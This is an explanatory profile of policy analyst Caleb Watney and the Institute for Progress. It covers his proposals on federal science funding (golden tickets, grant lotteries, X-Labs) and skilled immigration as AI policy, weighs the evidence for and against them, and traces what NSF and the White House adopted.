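# Caleb Watney on science policy, talent and US AI competitiveness

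## Who is Caleb Watney, and what was the Institute for Progress set up to do?

Caleb Watney is an American policy analyst who works on how the US government funds science, admits skilled immigrants and deals with artificial intelligence. He and Alec Stapp founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank for innovation policy, and Watney was its co-chief executive until 2026. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, announced him as its managing director of public policy. He remains on IFP's board.

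Biographies give different years for IFP's founding. The Institute for Progress' page *Caleb Watney* gives 2021, while Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) gives 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant record *Institute for Progress — Policy Research* shows an award to "a new think tank" in October 2021, so Watney and Stapp founded IFP that year. They launched it publicly on 20 January 2022.

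Watney took a master's degree in economics at George Mason University, where he was also a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre with a free-market outlook. He then became a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, covering driverless cars, drones, robotics and AI. His next job was on the other side of the aisle, as director of innovation policy at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. His subjects there, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Caleb Watney*, were high-skill immigration, basic science funding, incentives for research and new technologies such as AI. That is close to the programme he later ran at IFP. (The same profile still lists him as IFP's co-CEO.)

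### The 2018 paper on AI

Watney had already set out much of the programme in October 2018, when he was at R Street. *Reducing Entry Barriers in the Development and Application of AI* (Watney, 2018) began with two worries that people usually treated separately: that only Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple would be able to build advanced AI, and that the rest of the economy was adopting AI very slowly. He argued that both problems arose because the inputs to AI were scarce, often because of government policy, and that scarcity favours wealthy firms.

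Skilled people were "perhaps the single biggest bottleneck". Specialists at top firms earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which few start-ups could match. The United States was training plenty of candidates, with 58,000 graduate students in computer science in 2015, 79% of them from abroad. But the H-1B, the main skilled work visa, was drawing twice as many applications as there were places. Sponsoring a worker cost about $5,000 plus paperwork, which large companies could manage more easily. Watney cited a draft survey of science and engineering PhD students. Before graduating, the foreign students were 45% more likely than Americans to want a start-up job, but afterwards they were 50% less likely to take one. The draft gives visa constraints as a possible explanation, not a proven one.

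He proposed releasing more government datasets and settling whether copyright law lets companies train AI on protected works. He had less to propose on hardware, which the field now calls compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems). He warned that trade tension with China could cut small firms off from chips made in Asia, but he left the case for bringing chipmaking back to the US outside the paper's scope.

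Watney wanted all this done before any attempt to break up the large technology companies. A break-up could damage some of the most productive firms in the economy if their critics were wrong, whereas lower barriers would do some good either way.

The paper has the same order of priorities as his later work, with talent first, and it also looks for a supply constraint that government created. It brings in rivalry between countries only near the end, as one more benefit. Watney also distinguished between applying existing AI and developing new systems at the technological frontier. The second category is an early version of what policymakers now call frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He did not discuss dangers from such systems in the paper, though he talked about the prospects for superintelligent AI on a podcast during his R Street years, according to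 the R Street Institute's notice *Caleb Watney appears in Cato's 'Building Tomorrow'*.

### The argument of the launch essay

IFP's founders made the case for a new organisation in the Institute for Progress' *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), published on launch day.

The founders started from signs that progress had slowed. Productivity growth had been declining since the 1970s. American life expectancy had stopped rising before the pandemic, then suffered its largest fall since the Second World War. A kilometre of new subway cost up to 15 times more in New York than in other cities. Scientific discoveries seemed to be getting less fundamental even as spending rose. The founders did not think ideas had run out, and pointed to mRNA vaccines, frequent rocket launches and advanced geothermal energy as technologies close at hand.

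They blamed government. Over fifty years, they argued, the country had multiplied its veto points (stages at which someone can block a decision), let partisan conflict raise the stakes of every dispute, and failed to invest in state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions). As an example, they said the federal government had reached the moon in 1969 but botched the production of a simple diagnostic test during the pandemic.

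This is the weakest step in the argument, because the founders didn't estimate how much of the slowdown policy had caused. They showed only that veto points and slow growth arrived in the same decades. One of their examples is also wrong as worded. They asked why no new nuclear plant had opened since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created in 1975, but dozens of reactors started up after that year. As of 2022, the claim was true only of plants first proposed after 1975.

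They added that policy could also speed things up. Government can "push" a technology by paying for research in advance, or "pull" it by paying for results, for instance with a prize or an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. They credited "pull" funding with part of the success of the Covid vaccines.

The founders argued that such changes could get through a gridlocked Congress because the issues in the headlines are the least likely to advance, while quieter ones pass. They counted 233 substantive bills passed by the Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021, nearly half of them in its last two months. IFP would therefore work on questions where the parties had not yet taken opposing sides, an approach the founders called "pulling the rope sideways". Federal agencies offered even more opportunity, because they make thousands of significant decisions a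 year with little publicity.

They chose the United States because they saw it as the only large liberal democracy that was open to immigrants. A technology continues to reflect the country that developed it, so it matters which country develops it first.

The founders justified another Washington think tank with a test borrowed from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. An issue had to be important, neglected and tractable. One example of neglect was in skilled immigration, where business groups lobbied for more H-1B visas, which tie a worker to one employer, and paid less attention to flexible routes such as the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability. Stapp was blunter about the older institutions. On the Then Do Better podcast episode *Alec Stapp*, he blamed inertia for much of non-profits' slowness to change.

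IFP's three original subjects were skilled immigration, biosecurity and metascience; AI was not one of them. Metascience is the study of how institutions fund, organise and reward science, and it includes experiments on funding methods. By mid-2026 IFP had widened biosecurity to biotechnology and added infrastructure and emerging technology, bringing the total to five areas. Watney oversaw the metascience, immigration and emerging technology teams.

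### State capacity and the entrepreneurial state

Three federal bodies matter for what Watney wrote next, and for most of his work on science:

- The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research in most fields outside medicine.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main federal funder of medical research.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies.

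In November 2022, Watney reviewed *How to Make an Entrepreneurial State*, a book by three European academics, for the journal American Affairs. In the review, *But Seriously, How Do We Make an Entrepreneurial State?*, he complained that the book had very little on how to make one and tried to supply some of what was missing.

Watney wrote that American state capacity had shrunk through "conservative anti-statism and progressive proceduralism", meaning roughly that the right distrusted government and the left burdened it with procedure. He was more specific about proceduralism, arguing that the internet has made officials' mistakes easier to see, and that officials protect themselves by following procedure because a decision that follows the rules looks fair even when the result is poor. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's research office during the Second World War, could give money to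 scientists he knew at his own discretion. Watney doubted that the public would applaud this today.

Watney preferred to create small units with real autonomy inside existing agencies. Some would compete with their parent agency, and he compared these to the streaming division that Netflix built apart from its DVD business. He had hopes for two new offices, one for high-risk medical research at NIH and one for applied technology at NSF. Other units would run experiments. Watney wanted a centre at NIH to test ways of choosing grants, similar to the one that tests new ways of paying for care before Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, adopt them. A new office is also easier to get through Congress than a new agency. He later showed the same preference for new organisations over repairing old ones when he proposed that the government fund independent research institutions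 called X-Labs.

The essay's evidence varies considerably in strength. The two new offices had no results yet, and the 40% saving in his example of a hip-replacement payment trial was hypothetical. The strong example is NASA, which used Other Transaction Authority, a legal power to sign agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts, to pay SpaceX as it reached set milestones in supplying the International Space Station, and the cost of reaching orbit fell steeply. But there an existing agency changed how it bought things, which owed little to a new autonomous office. Watney conceded that "we don't really know how to make an entrepreneurial state".

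The economists Henrekson and Stenkula (2023) argue in *Bottom-up Policies Trump Top-down Missions* that innovation policies built around government missions take too mechanical a view of growth, because an entrepreneur depends on many other people whose skills no agency can assemble in advance. Watney's favourite tools, prizes and milestone payments, avoid part of this criticism because they let the firm choose its method, although an official still picks the goal.

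### How IFP chooses and pursues an issue

Watney discussed the working method in April 2026 on Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk, in the episode *The Think Tank New Breed (IFP + FAI)* (2026). The other guest was Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which works to build a broad coalition on the right, while IFP seeks allies in both parties.

IFP wants people to judge it by its counterfactual impact, the difference its work makes compared with what would have happened without it. A think tank that campaigns for a bill already certain to pass, for example, has no counterfactual impact. The staff also advise agencies and brief congressional offices, according to the Institute for Progress' *Team* page. They apply the test of importance, neglect and tractability a second time within each subject. In immigration, they therefore focus on the executive branch's little-used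 visa powers rather than comprehensive reform in Congress.

The podcast also covered who should pitch a proposal to policymakers. Many think tanks hand a finished paper to a separate communications or outreach team. In the newer model, the person who wrote the proposal also takes it to Congress, where they can answer technical questions on the spot and learn which clause is causing trouble. The drawback is that the author then has a stake in the proposal's success and is badly placed to notice if it is wrong.

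In the launch essay, the founders asked why drilling for oil and gas on public land got easier regulatory treatment than drilling for geothermal heat. In August 2023 Aidan Mackenzie, an infrastructure fellow at IFP, made the argument at length, and the trade news site ThinkGeoEnergy publicised it in *Geothermal Should Be at a Level Playing Field in Permitting* (2023). In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, adopted two "categorical exclusions" for geothermal exploration, which exempt a type of project from an environmental assessment because experience shows that it does no significant harm. In April 2026, under a different administration, the bureau added an exclusion for exploration that disturbs up to 10 acres, as Cariaga (2026) reported in *BLM streamlines permitting for small-scale geothermal exploration*.

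IFP asked for this change before it happened, but the timing does not show that IFP caused it. The debt-limit law of June 2023, passed two months before Mackenzie's article, had already allowed agencies to adopt each other's exclusions. The Bureau of Land Management took its two from the Forest Service and the Navy. In *BLM adopts categorical exclusions to expedite geothermal energy permitting*, it justified the move by citing those agencies' good experience. The geothermal industry wanted the change too. Mackenzie told Heatmap, a climate news site, that it was "a very good step in the right direction" and did not claim credit in that remark. The 2024 exclusions covered only exploration, so a company that found heat still faced further review before developing it. The change was also not Watney's own project, since he did not oversee the infrastructure team.

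In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, which had funded IFP from the start, praised its "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but gave no calculation to support this. Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund, which Watney now oversees, applies a stricter test to housing grants. *Housing reforms we want to help fund* (Armlovich 2026) explains that the fund can justify spending about $470 per additional home in six expensive metropolitan areas. A $1 million grant therefore has to account for roughly 2,100 homes, after deductions for uncertainty, for what would have happened anyway and for the work of other advocates.

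### Progress studies and abundance

IFP belongs to two overlapping movements, progress studies and abundance. Progress studies is an attempt to learn why living standards and technology advance faster in some times and places than in others, and how to speed them up. The economist Tyler Cowen and the technology executive Patrick Collison proposed the name in 2019, and both supported IFP. The abundance movement is more political. Its advocates say government mostly subsidises things that stay scarce, and should instead make it easier to produce what people need, such as homes, clean energy and medicines. The best-known statement of this view is *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. On a Lawfare podcast, Thompson called for more experiments in how science gets done, which is close to Watney's own position. Stapp linked IFP to these movements early on, telling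 the podcast Tech Refactored that he and Watney had worked on the centre-right and the centre-left and had connections on both sides.

Both movements prize state capacity, but there is a serious objection to the idea that it makes countries richer. Murphy (2020), writing in the *Cato Journal*, summarises two versions. The economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter say the link between strong states and wealth is survivorship bias, because rich countries with weak states did not last and so are missing from the data. Bryan Caplan doubts that strong states cause the wealth, since the social and cultural conditions that allowed a strong state to emerge may have also produced the wealth. If either is right, a country could rebuild its agencies without growing any faster.

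A reply can be drawn from Watney's entrepreneurial state essay. In it he compared ways of running an agency within one government, rather than rich and poor countries, and wanted randomised trials to find out which ways worked. A trial of two payment models avoids survivorship bias, and culture is the same in both arms. The reply works for particular reforms, but not for the launch essay's bigger claim that lost state capacity helps explain fifty years of slowing progress, because nobody can run a trial of that claim.

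## What does he think is wrong with federal science funding, and what became of his remedy?

Watney thinks the federal government's science grants are too small and too cautiously chosen. Usually a university scientist proposes one project, a panel of other scientists scores it, and the winner gets a few years of funding to carry it out. The standard NIH grant of this kind is the R01. Watney would keep such grants, but he complains that they leave out some kinds of work.

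He made the case to a general audience in the Institute for Progress' *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* (2025), first published in the New York Times that March. His main example is Katalin Karikó, who in the early 1990s wanted to use messenger RNA to make the body produce its own medicines. NIH reviewers repeatedly turned her down, and her career stalled. Her research, which Watney says was delayed by a decade, later changed the course of the pandemic and won a Nobel Prize.

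One case, picked because it ended in a Nobel Prize, can't show how often reviewers are wrong. Sharma, Watney and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants*, cited broader research in which a different set of experts changed nearly a quarter of award decisions. So the panels are inconsistent, though that alone doesn't prove they are biased against bold ideas.

Watney also thinks the system wastes scientists' time. They can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and they are 43 on average when they win their first traditional NIH grant. He wrote in the Times that project leaders spend nearly half their time on paperwork and administration, but in a later essay he changed this to the stronger claim that they spend nearly half their time on grant writing. IFP's own figure is up to 44% for grant writing and reporting together.

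When the Times essay appeared, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting staff at NIH and NSF. Watney opposed its approach. NIH planned to cap overhead payments to universities at 15% of a grant, which he said would take $4 billion a year out of biomedical research. He agreed that open-ended overhead payments encourage universities to spend more, but he compared science funding to venture capital, where nobody judges a firm by how little it spends.

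He was less certain about solutions in *The Metascience 101 Podcast Series*, nine episodes that the Institute for Progress recorded in 2023 and released in 2024. He gave American science a "B minus". He said the way government funds science has barely changed, even though Einstein needed little more than a chalkboard and some colleagues, while finding the Higgs boson took thousands of scientists and a machine costing billions.

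He discussed several alternatives on the podcast. An agency could fund a person and let them change direction, but this tends to favour people who are already well known. It could give each reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes. Or it could draw lots among proposals above a certain standard. Watney said that nobody had rigorous evidence on how well any of these methods work, and he wanted funders to gather it over the next ten years.

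### Testing ways of giving out grants

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress described a funding experiment in its response to a White House request for ideas. Much as in a drug trial, NIH would randomly choose which of its review panels get golden tickets, then track how novel and influential the resulting research is. If the panels chose for themselves, the more adventurous ones would probably volunteer, and nobody could tell whether the tickets or the panels explained any difference in the research.

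The lottery that Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2022 would give some unfunded proposals a "second chance". NSF would review proposals as usual and fund its favourites, then award further grants by drawing lots among the remaining proposals that reviewers had judged worthy. There would be plenty of entries, because an NSF report had rated nearly 70% of proposals as equally meritorious while only a third received funding.

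NSF would then compare the lottery winners with the scientists it had picked through its normal process. If the lottery winners produced weaker research, that would be evidence that the panels choose better than chance. If the two groups did equally well, NSF might be spending too much effort on choosing. And if the lottery brought in more young or unconventional researchers who did just as well, the normal process might be penalising them unfairly.

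Reviewers would already have screened everything in the draw, so a tie would be evidence against their final ranking, but NSF would learn nothing from it about the first screening. The proposal also capped lottery grants at twice the median size, which a fair comparison would have to account for. A second-chance draw would not save applicants much time either, since everyone would still write a full proposal, which takes 116 hours on average at NSF.

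Watney and his co-authors wanted Congress to authorise a pilot. The CHIPS and Science Act, which passed later in 2022, told NSF more generally to consider alternatives to its usual review. In September 2023 NSF signed an agreement with IFP to design and run experiments, with a group of metascience researchers IFP had brought together.

The first experiment tested golden tickets. Stuart Buck, who runs the Good Science Project, a research reform group, wrote in rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* in 2025 that NSF was running the pilot privately and that the results might not become public. When the White House recommended golden tickets in July 2026, it mentioned NSF's pilot but gave no results. This is a poor outcome so far for a project meant to produce evidence, because other agencies can't learn from the pilot without seeing its results.

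### The X-Labs proposal

Watney's largest proposal is for the government to fund whole research organisations. He set it out in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, part of a collection that IFP and three other groups published in May 2025. There would be four kinds of award:

- **X01 (Excellence)** would fund institutes for open-ended basic science. The agency picks an outstanding team and lets it choose its own questions. Watney's models are the Janelia Research Campus and the Arc Institute, both of which rely on philanthropy.
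- **X02 (Execution)** would fund a team for a limited time to remove one defined bottleneck, such as a missing dataset or instrument.
- **X03 (Experimentation)** would fund organisations that hand out grants themselves, so that people with good judgement can back an idea before most experts accept it.
- **X04 (Exploration)** would give a new group $1 million to $3 million, over about two years, to plan a lab and test its idea before applying for one of the larger awards.

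An X02 lab is close to a focused research organisation, a time-limited nonprofit team built to remove one scientific bottleneck. Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed these organisations in 2020, and Marblestone's Convergent Research has since launched ten with philanthropic money. Watney contributed a way for federal agencies to fund them, alongside other kinds of independent lab.

Each full lab would get $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. He put the typical R01 at around $600,000 a year, so even the smallest award would equal 16 or 17 of them. The White House uses $250,000 for an R01, which would make the gap wider. After seven years, no more than 70% of the labs could win a second term, which would make room for newcomers and keep the list of recipients from becoming permanent.

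The cap is in tension with another of Watney's aims, giving engineers and staff scientists stable careers. With 25 labs, at least eight would have to lose their funding after seven years, even if all 25 had done well. This is less of a problem if many of them are X02 teams, which expect to close anyway.

Agencies would pay through Other Transaction Authority, the power NASA used with SpaceX. Parts of NSF and NIH already have it, so the programme could start without a new law. Watney warned that these agreements take skill to write and wanted agencies to hire people who had written them at NASA or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

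In the May version, Watney called for 20 labs, with money moved from the existing budgets of NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy. In August 2025 the Institute for Progress published a second version in *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of AI projects, in which he asked for 25. He didn't explain the increase. Twenty-five labs would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. He described both versions as roughly 1% of the three agencies' science budgets. That estimate is right if most labs are small or mid-sized, but 25 labs at the maximum funding level would cost nearer 2%.

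### Why AI for science would need such labs

The August version is based on Watney's belief that AI could greatly speed up science, and through science the economy, but that the usual grants can't pay for the work involved. Training a scientific model takes computing power, large datasets and a permanent team of engineers and scientists, who often can't tell at the start which direction will succeed. An R01 pays for a plan fixed in advance, and graduate students who soon leave do much of the work.

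His two main examples are AlphaFold and Evo 2. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape in minutes, while laboratory work took months or years. Evo 2 learned from more than 9 trillion letters of DNA and can identify harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. AlphaFold came from Google's DeepMind and Evo 2 from the Arc Institute, so neither started with an ordinary federal grant.

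Evo 2 is the better example, because a nonprofit built it in much the way an X01 lab would work. IFP's December 2025 response points out that DeepMind, in building AlphaFold, depended on a protein-prediction contest that NIH paid for. It also needed the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which tens of thousands of experimental scientists contributed. Older kinds of public funding therefore contributed a good deal to AlphaFold, and a company paid for the rest. Watney answers that companies ultimately work on what serves their products and will leave many useful scientific models unbuilt. This is plausible, though two famous successes can't show how often labs of this kind fail.

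He wrote that scientific innovation accounts for about 50% of annual GDP growth and 25% of productivity growth since the Second World War. These figures can't both describe the same thing, because productivity is only one source of GDP growth, along with more workers and more equipment, and a quarter of productivity's contribution would be well under half of the total. The 25% probably refers to government-funded research and the 50% to new technology of every kind.

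He also wrote that an extra dollar of public research adds $2 to $5 to GDP. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* warns that estimates of this return vary wildly with the method and the data. Even a reliable average would be little help in predicting the return on an X-Lab, since nobody had yet funded one. Watney didn't estimate how much AI would add, but the case for the labs doesn't depend on these numbers.

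### What NSF built

In December 2025 NSF asked for public comment on a programme it called Tech Labs. It launched the programme in May 2026 as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. That averages at most $150 million a year, enough for three labs at $50 million a year each or fifteen at $10 million, compared with Watney's 25.

NSF kept several main features of Watney's proposal. The labs are independent organisations with full-time teams, the awards are large and last for several years, and the agency uses Other Transaction Authority. But NSF picks the subjects and pays labs as they reach agreed milestones. The first two subjects were instruments for sensing and imaging, and parts for connecting quantum computers. NSF also wants the labs to take a technology from an early concept to the point where private investors will pay to expand it.

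NSF's programme is much closer to X02 than to X01. In the May 2025 version, Watney attached milestones to X02 awards, while X01 labs were meant to let scientists choose their own questions. The programme also has no equivalent of X03, the labs that would give out their own grants.

In September 2026 NSF invited proposals on a third subject, AI for physical systems. It expected to open two more before the end of the year, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

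Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, interviewed the officials in charge on 1 December. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, said that every lab NSF selects begins with a "phase zero" of about nine months, in which it has to show some technical progress and work out what kind of organisation it should be. This serves part of the purpose of Watney's X04 grants, except that his planning money would come before selection. The programme only opened in May, so no lab can finish phase zero before early 2027, and there are no results to judge yet.

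NSF said that think tanks and metascience experts had informed the design, but did not name any. The change of name from Tech Labs to Watney's own term suggests that his paper was one of the influences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* also says he helped bring the idea into government, although the federation has worked with him and is not neutral.

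### The White House report and the Office of Metascience

Watney's ideas are easier to trace in *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), the report that OSTP director Michael Kratsios sent to President Trump on 21 July 2026. Kratsios set out to revise the system that Vannevar Bush proposed in 1945. He recommended golden tickets, faster grants, longer grants to individual scientists and a wider range of research organisations, and he called NSF's X-Labs a "proof of concept".

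At least six of the endnotes cite work by Watney or IFP. Two cite his May 2025 paper on X-Labs, one of them for a summary of the different kinds of lab. Three cite other IFP authors on overhead payments, NIH reform and brain mapping. The sixth cites the 2022 lottery memo, but only to support a point about hiding applicants' identities from reviewers. The lottery idea itself has made little progress, and in the chapter on funding Kratsios mentioned random selection of grants only as something Britain had studied.

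The White House report's wording is stronger evidence than its endnotes. In May 2025 Watney wrote that large-scale data collection was "infeasible under the fragmented structure of traditional academic grants", and the report uses the same phrase without an endnote. Its passage on metascience units closely follows IFP's December 2025 response, including the suggested NIH trial of golden tickets. Watney oversaw IFP's metascience team, but the response came from the organisation, so it isn't evidence that he drafted it himself.

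Both IFP and Kratsios wanted each science agency to have a metascience unit close to its director, with the power to make other offices take part in experiments. Kratsios warned that units without this power would only produce reports. On 8 October 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research. It promised to share the experiments and findings, which would be a clear improvement on the private golden-ticket pilot. NSF had not yet advertised for someone to run the office, and its effectiveness will depend largely on whether that person can require reluctant colleagues to join a trial.

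### Objections to the new labs

NSF's version may give up the open inquiry that Watney wanted. He argued that scientists often can't know the best direction in advance, and a lab that must meet milestones on a subject officials chose may struggle to pursue an unexpected result. A scientist like Karikó, with an unpopular idea and little standing, might have done no better under a programme that selects impressive teams. Golden tickets or small X03 grants would have suited her more.

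NSF replies that the labs can adapt as they go, and phase zero gives them time to change their plans. Milestones also let the agency stop funding a lab that isn't working, which is harder with a seven-year grant that requires few reports. Ordinary grants are still available for open-ended research. Kratsios also recommended institutes devoted to curiosity-driven science, which would be much like X01, but NSF's programme doesn't include them.

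Another objection is that X-Labs would take money from ordinary research. The Trump administration made that suspicion reasonable when its 2026 budget request asked Congress to cut NSF from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, though Congress kept most of the money. At $150 million a year, X-Labs would take less than 2% of the old budget and nearly 4% of the smaller one. Watney had opposed indiscriminate cuts in a piece for the Times, and he described X-Labs as an addition to existing grants. But his May 2025 version would have funded the labs from the budgets of the agencies that make those grants, so other research would have lost some money even without a cut.

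The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* notes that the White House budget office has proposed new rules for federal grants that work against Kratsios's promise of less bureaucracy. One would bar scientists from using grant money to pay for publishing their results unless Congress or the agency had approved it beforehand. X-Labs may escape some of these rules because they use Other Transaction Authority, but the rules would still apply to scientists on ordinary grants, whose paperwork Watney originally complained about.

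## Why does he treat skilled immigration and computing power as AI policy?

Watney thinks a country needs scarce inputs, such as skilled people and computing power, to build AI. Visa and chip rules affect the supply of those inputs, so he considers them AI policy even when officials classify them differently. In his 2018 paper, he ranked skilled people as the scarcest input and worried that small firms would fall behind the technology giants. IFP later made much the same argument about competition with China.

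The change was gradual. In July 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to send home foreign students whose universities moved classes online, Watney argued in the Atlantic that American innovation relied on foreign talent, strong universities and dense clusters such as Silicon Valley, and that the pandemic was damaging all three. More than 80% of foreign doctoral students in AI stayed in the United States after graduating. If they stopped coming, he warned, the loss would compound, because skilled people go where other skilled people already are. He named Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom as the countries competing for them, and did not mention China. By January 2022, in IFP's launch essay, he and Stapp were arguing that it matters which country develops a technology first, which implies that a visa backlog is also a security problem.

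### The case for recruiting AI talent

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the detailed case in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, published in March 2025. Jeremy Neufeld led IFP's immigration work under Watney, who was then co-CEO.

Most of the figures come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Of the 50 American start-ups on Forbes' 2019 list of promising AI companies, 66% had an immigrant founder, and an estimated 72% of those founders had first come to the country on student visas. Foreign nationals earned more than half of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded from 2015 to 2017.

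IFP overstates the first figure when it says in its summary that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups. The figure includes any company with at least one immigrant founder. The list also predates most of the current AI boom, although IFP reached a similar conclusion about founders in a newer paper that April.

A foreign student who wants to stay in the US usually starts with Optional Practical Training (OPT), which allows a year of work after graduation, or three years if their degree is in science or engineering. An employer then has to win them an H-1B visa in a lottery for 85,000 places a year, and later sponsor them for a green card, which gives permanent residence. Universities are exempt from the H-1B cap. Neufeld (2025) argues that the exemption makes them a "default sanctuary", where researchers who might otherwise have joined or started a company stay for the visa.

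Some foreign doctoral graduates leave the United States. In 2017, 87% of those in computer science said they intended to stay, while at least 65% of each year's science and engineering graduates since 2000 have stayed. In a survey of people with AI doctorates, a third of those who had left called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision, so easier visas would keep only some of the people who now leave.

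IFP made 11 recommendations, and these four would change the main routes:

- **Add AI jobs to Schedule A.** Employers seeking a green card for a worker normally have to show that no suitable American is available. Schedule A is a list of shortage occupations that skip much of this process, and it covers only nurses and physical therapists. The Department of Labor could add AI occupations without Congress. The number of green cards would stay the same, so other applicants would wait longer.
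- **Fix the O-1A visa.** Consular officers have refused this extraordinary-ability visa to start-up founders who could not prove that they planned to go home. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could change their own rules so that applicants may openly seek permanent residence.
- **Renew visas inside the United States.** AI researchers who travel abroad can wait months for a new visa before they return to work. Renewal at home was the usual method until 2004, and the State Department could restore it under existing regulations.
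- **Reissue unused green cards.** More than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorised have gone unused. IFP thinks the administration could reissue them by itself. This is legally less certain than the other three, because Congress passed laws for the earlier recaptures in 2000 and 2005.

### What skilled immigration does to American workers

The H-1B lottery provides some of the best evidence because it determines at random which companies can hire the worker they applied for. *America's Self-Inflicted Brain Drain*, an article in the journal Intereconomics, summarises research on the lotteries of 2014 to 2018. Start-ups that lost were less likely to raise further venture capital, be sold or list on the stock market. Multinational companies created about 0.4 jobs abroad for every H-1B position they could not fill.

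IFP also relies on the economists Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber, who found that foreign science and engineering workers could explain 30% to 50% of American productivity growth between 1990 and 2010. Their evidence is broader than the lottery evidence but less reliable, because they compared cities and one city's gain may partly be another's loss, which would make the national figure too high.

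The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, makes the opposing case in *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation*. It argues that loopholes let employers pay H-1B workers less than Americans and hire them without first looking for an American. It is especially worried about recent graduates.

Economists disagree about how H-1B workers' pay compares with that of similar Americans. George Borjas found that H-1B workers earn 16% less. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek corrected what they considered errors in the same analysis and got 5% less, while Michael Clemens got 6% more. These figures don't measure whether Americans lost jobs or pay rises. City Journal cites research on that question, which found that foreign science and engineering workers raised the average income of their American-born counterparts by almost 5%, through complementary skills and new inventions. Young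 Americans applying for the same first jobs could still have lost out despite that average gain.

The Institute for Progress accepts part of the complaint. In January 2025 it proposed replacing the H-1B lottery and said the change could almost double the programme's economic value without adding a visa. A year later, according to its *High-Skilled Immigration* page, it published a paper on closing a payroll-tax exemption that makes foreign graduates on Optional Practical Training cheaper to employ than Americans.

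Foreign researchers could also take home what they learn, or pass secrets to a foreign government. The first risk partly supports IFP's position, since most graduates want to stay and refusing them visas sends their knowledge abroad anyway. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* adds that openness is the main American advantage, and that policies meant to compete with China have reduced it.

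The espionage objection is harder to answer, because someone who stays for decades can still pass on secrets. IFP's March 2025 talent report did not address it, even though one recommendation, "Project Paperclip 2.0", would have the Defense Department recruit researchers from Chinese AI laboratories. IFP separately recommended screening personnel at the most sensitive data centres. Limiting screening to sensitive sites would leave most universities and companies open to foreign researchers, but officials would have to know in advance which work needed protection.

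### Washington moved the other way

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. One federal judge upheld it, but another struck it down in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, as HR Dive reported. The administration renewed the payment in September 2026, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). A second judge blocked the payment late that month.

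By then DHS had tried a different legal route. In August it proposed a $103,265 fee on all 85,000 H-1B petitions under the annual cap. Unlike the 2025 payment, the new fee would also apply to petitions for foreign students already in the country. DHS wanted to raise $8.8 billion a year towards the cost of the legal immigration system, and assumed that employers would file as many petitions as before.

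The Institute for Progress disputed that assumption in September, after Watney had left as co-CEO. It estimated that employers seriously wanted about 243,000 H-1B workers, so demand would have to fall by 65% before any of the 85,000 places went unused. IFP collected five estimates of the likely fall, ranging from 63% to 91%, and all but the lowest were above 65%.

These estimates are less independent than they appear, because three of them use Borjas's simulation method with different pay gaps. The 91% figure is the fall in petitions from abroad under the 2025 payment, which employers could avoid by hiring someone already in the country. Another estimate comes from IFP's survey of companies that sponsor H-1B workers, and those companies have a reason to exaggerate. Even so, a large fall looks much more likely than no fall at all, which is what DHS assumed. IFP conceded that a lower fee might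 help by directing scarce visas to the workers employers value most.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) turned to the previous stage, Optional Practical Training (OPT). Its *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a graduate's first OPT permit and $30,000 for any later one. DHS said it had found schools and employers running "pay-to-stay" schemes, and it wanted schools to be more selective. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, Shen (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that schools would have to pay the fee, and that a flat charge unrelated to the programme's costs is a tax that falls mostly on honest participants.

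Together, the two proposals would add $203,265 in fees, split between the university and the employer, for a science graduate who took a first OPT permit, the two-year extension and then an H-1B. A large technology company might pay its share for a star researcher, but a start-up would find that much harder, which was Watney's original worry in 2018.

The administration does not share his view that skilled immigration is AI policy. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy", as Lawfare reported.

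### Building data centres at home

Watney's colleagues on the emerging technology team did most of IFP's detailed work on computing power. They wanted the United States to build data centres faster and to sell fewer advanced chips to China.

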